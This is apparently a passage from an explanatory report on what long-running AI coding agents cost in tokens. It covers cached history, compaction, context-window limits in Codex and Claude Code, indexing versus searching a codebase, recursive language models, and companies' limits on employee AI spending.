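Without caching, the server rereads the whole history on every turn. The request on turn t contains *at* tokens and needs 2Ld(at)² attention operations under full attention, which adds up to about 2Lda²T³/3 over T turns. This is T/3 times the work of reading the finished history once, or about 33 times for 100 turns. With a KV cache, the server makes each comparison only once, so prefill for the whole run takes about as much work as one reading of the finished history.

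### What coding agents spend

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models fix 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents kept their full history, as in the formula above. They used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in a single round.

Cached history was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest category of spending in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars, even though each cached token was cheap. In the 100-turn example, cached history makes up 98% of the input tokens and 80% of the input bill at Opus 5's prices. In one run traced turn by turn, the cost of the cached history rose steadily, while the sudden jumps in cost came when the agent added new material, for example by opening a file or running tests.

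Agents also reread text by reopening files. In the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier one on the same file. The second copy stays in the history. If an agent reopens a 5,000-token file at turn 20 of 100, the remaining 80 requests include about 400,000 extra tokens in total.

On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many. Such differences are less surprising given that, if turns are of similar size, token use grows quadratically with the number of turns. An agent then needs only 1.4 times as many turns to use twice as many tokens, and 5.5 times as many to use 30 times as many.

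Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the one with the second fewest, then leveled off. The runs that used the most tokens contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which suggests that the agent was often stuck. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

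This makes it hard to set a budget for a task in advance. Of the tasks that human experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all the models underestimated it. Predictions by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task and correlated moderately with actual use.

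Newer models may waste fewer turns than these. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can help predict a new task's cost, and that describing the task more carefully substantially lowers token use for some tasks.

### Compaction makes growth linear

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary once it reaches a set limit. If the limit is K tokens and the summary has s, the history repeatedly grows from s to K, and its average length is (K + s)/2. Over T turns, the agent then sends about

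T(K + s)/2

input tokens, which is proportional to T.

OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* gives an example with a limit of 200,000 tokens. With that limit and summaries of 10,000 tokens, the 400-turn run in the table would send about 41 million tokens instead of 160 million. With Opus 5.5, the cost would fall from $36 to $13, which includes four compactions at about 30 cents each.

Lowering the limit further saves money only up to a point, because the agent then compacts more often. If one compaction costs C, the part of the average cost per turn that depends on the limit is

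r(K + s)/2 + aC/(K − s)

This is lowest when K − s = √(2aC/r), which gives a limit of about 80,000 tokens in this example. The 400 turns would then cost about $10, only $3 less than with the higher limit. The formula also leaves out the cost of anything the agent forgets.

How much information a coding agent loses when it summarizes its history depends on what it keeps. *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the summary replaces the model's replies and the tool results but leaves the user's messages unchanged. If the history is still too long, Codex deletes the earliest messages. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* warns that a summary may lose exact file names, column names, code details or the reason for a decision.

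An agent that detects a missing detail can reread the file, which uses more tokens. But it may not detect the gap if, for example, its summary of the pump manuals includes the P-40's filter interval without the rule about dusty sites.

Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers a partial remedy. By default, its automatic compaction starts when the history fills 90% of the context window. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect can warn it beforehand to save important content there.

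### Context limits in Codex and Claude Code

Codex limits GPT-5.6 to a window of 272,000 tokens, although OpenAI's API accepts far more. It compacts the history before the window fills, at no more than 90% of the limit, or 244,800 tokens. In *The Context Window Gap*, Vaughan (2026) dates the limit to a version released on July 18, 2026. Some paying users called the change a "severe regression", but Vaughan considers it sensible engineering.

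Anthropic made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists a native window of a million tokens for Opus 4.7 and later and for Sonnet 5 and 5.5. Users can still configure when the software compacts.

Prices explain part of the difference. OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts starts at the same 272,000 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the 400-turn run would cost about $134 without compaction and $28 if compacted near 244,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 has no surcharge, so the same limit would save much less.

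Epoch AI reports that OpenAI calls avoiding "context bloat" a key design goal for Codex, and that senior employees have advised against raising the default context length. OpenAI may believe that most work does not need a million tokens, or that the savings outweigh any loss in performance. If serving costs keep growing in proportion to length, as Claude's response times suggest, keeping an agent's memory in the prompt could become economical. If they grow quadratically, Epoch AI expects external memory and frequent compaction to be the better choice.

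A larger window can sometimes reduce token use. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a customer says it raised its agent's limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and the agent then used fewer tokens overall. This is plausible for tasks that barely exceed 200,000 tokens, because avoiding one compaction also avoids the rereading that follows. In very long runs, however, the average history would more than double, so the agent would have to finish in fewer than half as many turns to use fewer tokens. The customer gives no figures for the savings, and the statement is part of Anthropic's advertising.

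### Indexing a codebase or searching it on demand

A coding agent needs a way to find the right files. Some products embed the whole codebase in advance, while others let the agent search the files with tools such as grep.

Claude Code searches a codebase on demand instead of indexing it in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* mainly argues that an index can't keep up when thousands of engineers change the code. The index may return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is out of date. Searching the live files avoids this, and nobody has to build an index or upload it to a server.

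Early versions of Claude Code used a local vector database. According to Vadim, in *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, has said that letting the model search consistently worked better. Vadim notes that Anthropic never published the comparison. In jxnl (2025), *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too*, a developer of Cline, another coding agent, similarly argues that code has a logical structure an agent can follow directly, so searching by similarity adds needless complexity.

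The case for an index is strongest when the user does not know the right name. A developer might ask where a program handles authentication when the relevant file, middleware/session.ts, does not contain that word. This example comes from Tech Dev Notes' (2026) copy of the documentation for Cursor, a code editor that indexes code in advance. The documentation recommends using both the index and grep, and reports 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about a codebase than with grep alone. The gain is largest in codebases with at least 1,000 files.

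The measured effect on everyday work is smaller. AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk describe an experiment in which Cursor turned semantic search on for some users and off for others. In codebases with at least 1,000 files, users with semantic search kept 2.6% more of the agent's code. Dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common without it. These averages include many requests for which semantic search makes no difference, so the benefit may be larger for the rest. The speaker works for turbopuffer, which sells a search database.

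GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports an even smaller gain. Adding semantic search to the agent cut time per task by 2% and did not change quality. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, likewise sees no measurable gain in evaluations, according to NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval*. Augment Code, a startup that indexes code in advance, replies that the benefit appears in large private codebases, which models have not seen in training. That could explain why tests on public code show little benefit, but Augment has a commercial interest in the argument.

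The index is cheap enough that its price is hardly an obstacle. Embedding a codebase of 1.4 million tokens costs about three cents, as much as one more turn with Opus 5.5 for an agent with 100,000 tokens of history. The index therefore pays for itself if it saves a single search.

Updating an index can also take little computation. Plushcap's *Securely indexing large codebases* summarizes how Cursor detects changes with a Merkle tree. Each file has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and each folder has a hash calculated from the hashes of the items inside it. If a folder's hash is unchanged, the software can skip everything in it. Cursor also reuses indexes that a user's teammates have already built, so the team shares the one-time work of indexing. These techniques weaken the argument that indexes give outdated results, though an index can still lag behind the newest edits.

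### When to load something whole

An assistant that receives a document can either put all of it in the prompt or search it. A similar choice arises with the descriptions of the tools an agent can use. Anthropic describes a Claude Code setting that loads all these descriptions at the start if they fit in 10% of the context window. Otherwise, the agent searches for the ones it needs.

Ten percent of a million-token window is 100,000 tokens. With Opus 5.5, a warm cache was cheaper than retrieval below that same length, but that limit came from the cache discount and the amount retrieved, not the size of the window.

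The French company Mistral offers a middle way between rereading a text and indexing it once. Its *Agentic Search* argues that a single search often finds the right document but gives the model no way to open it, go to the relevant table and check the surrounding text. An agent can take these steps, but it resends its history at each one, so the cost of a difficult question can also grow quadratically.

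### Leaving the text outside the prompt

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps the entire text out of the main model's prompt. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and, if necessary, sends pieces to another model. After each step, the main model sees only a short extract of what the code printed, so its history grows slowly however much text the code has processed.

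To find which pump manuals disagree about lubricants, the main model could write a loop that sends each manual to a smaller model to list the recommended lubricants. The program would store the twelve lists for the main model to compare. Reading all the manuals would cost five cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the smaller model, compared with $2.00 for Opus 5.5 without caching and ten cents with a warm cache. The main model's own steps and the lists would add a little to that cost. The answer's accuracy would depend on how reliably the smaller model finds every lubricant.

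Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini for the pieces. CodeQA consists of questions about codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining information from several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

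| Test | Length (tokens) | GPT-5, full text | Compaction | Claude Code, text in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($1.25) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
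| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 6.5 ($2.99) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The recursive method is not always cheaper. On OOLONG, it scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 alone but cost three times as much. Its cost there averaged $0.43 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of $0.85. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median run with the full text, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. The researchers describe runaway costs from calls to other models as an unsolved problem.

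Some of the comparisons are uneven because Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a different and more expensive model, and the compaction agent used the very small GPT-5 nano to write its summaries. OpenCode, another coding agent, used GPT-5 with the text in a file and scored 64.0 on CodeQA and 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly more than the recursive model. Moving the text out of the prompt seems to be what matters for finding information.

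Calls to a second model help most when the task involves nearly the whole text. Without them, the score on OOLONG fell from 56.0 to 36.0. But the calls can hurt performance if the main model writes poor code. Qwen3-Coder, which made many syntax errors, scored 66.0 on CodeQA without them and 56.0 with them. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) drops the requirement for recursive calls and focuses on choosing the best of several candidate programs.

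### Employers put limits on spending

Until early 2026, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked its staff by token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that both dropped their leaderboards and that Uber set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month. A senior Uber executive had said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that Meta and AT&T were also limiting employees' use by mid-June.

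Other companies followed. The software company Atlassian gave its employees "AI wallets", according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026). Moore's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced limits on token use in August. Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026) reports that Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October.

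At the consulting firm Accenture, a leaked memo set central funding for Claude at $29 per person per month. Spending above that required approval and was charged to a project budget. Some employees had reportedly been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that $29 was a firm limit and said the figure illustrated one part of its funding approach, according to Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*.

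Under any of these limits, the number of runs an agent can make depends heavily on the length of its history. Counting only input, at Opus 5.5's prices with caching, Uber's $1,500 pays for about 500 runs of 100 turns but only 41 runs of 400 turns. With compaction at 200,000 tokens, it pays for 114 of the 400-turn runs. Accenture's $29 covers nine runs of 100 turns and, without compaction, no runs of 400 turns.

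Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind its competitors. This assumes that the extra tokens produce useful work, but the most expensive coding runs view the same files repeatedly, which casts doubt on that assumption. Still, a monthly limit per person is a crude remedy because it stops productive runs as well as wasteful ones. AT&T also sends queries to cheaper models where possible, which Blake says cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56%.
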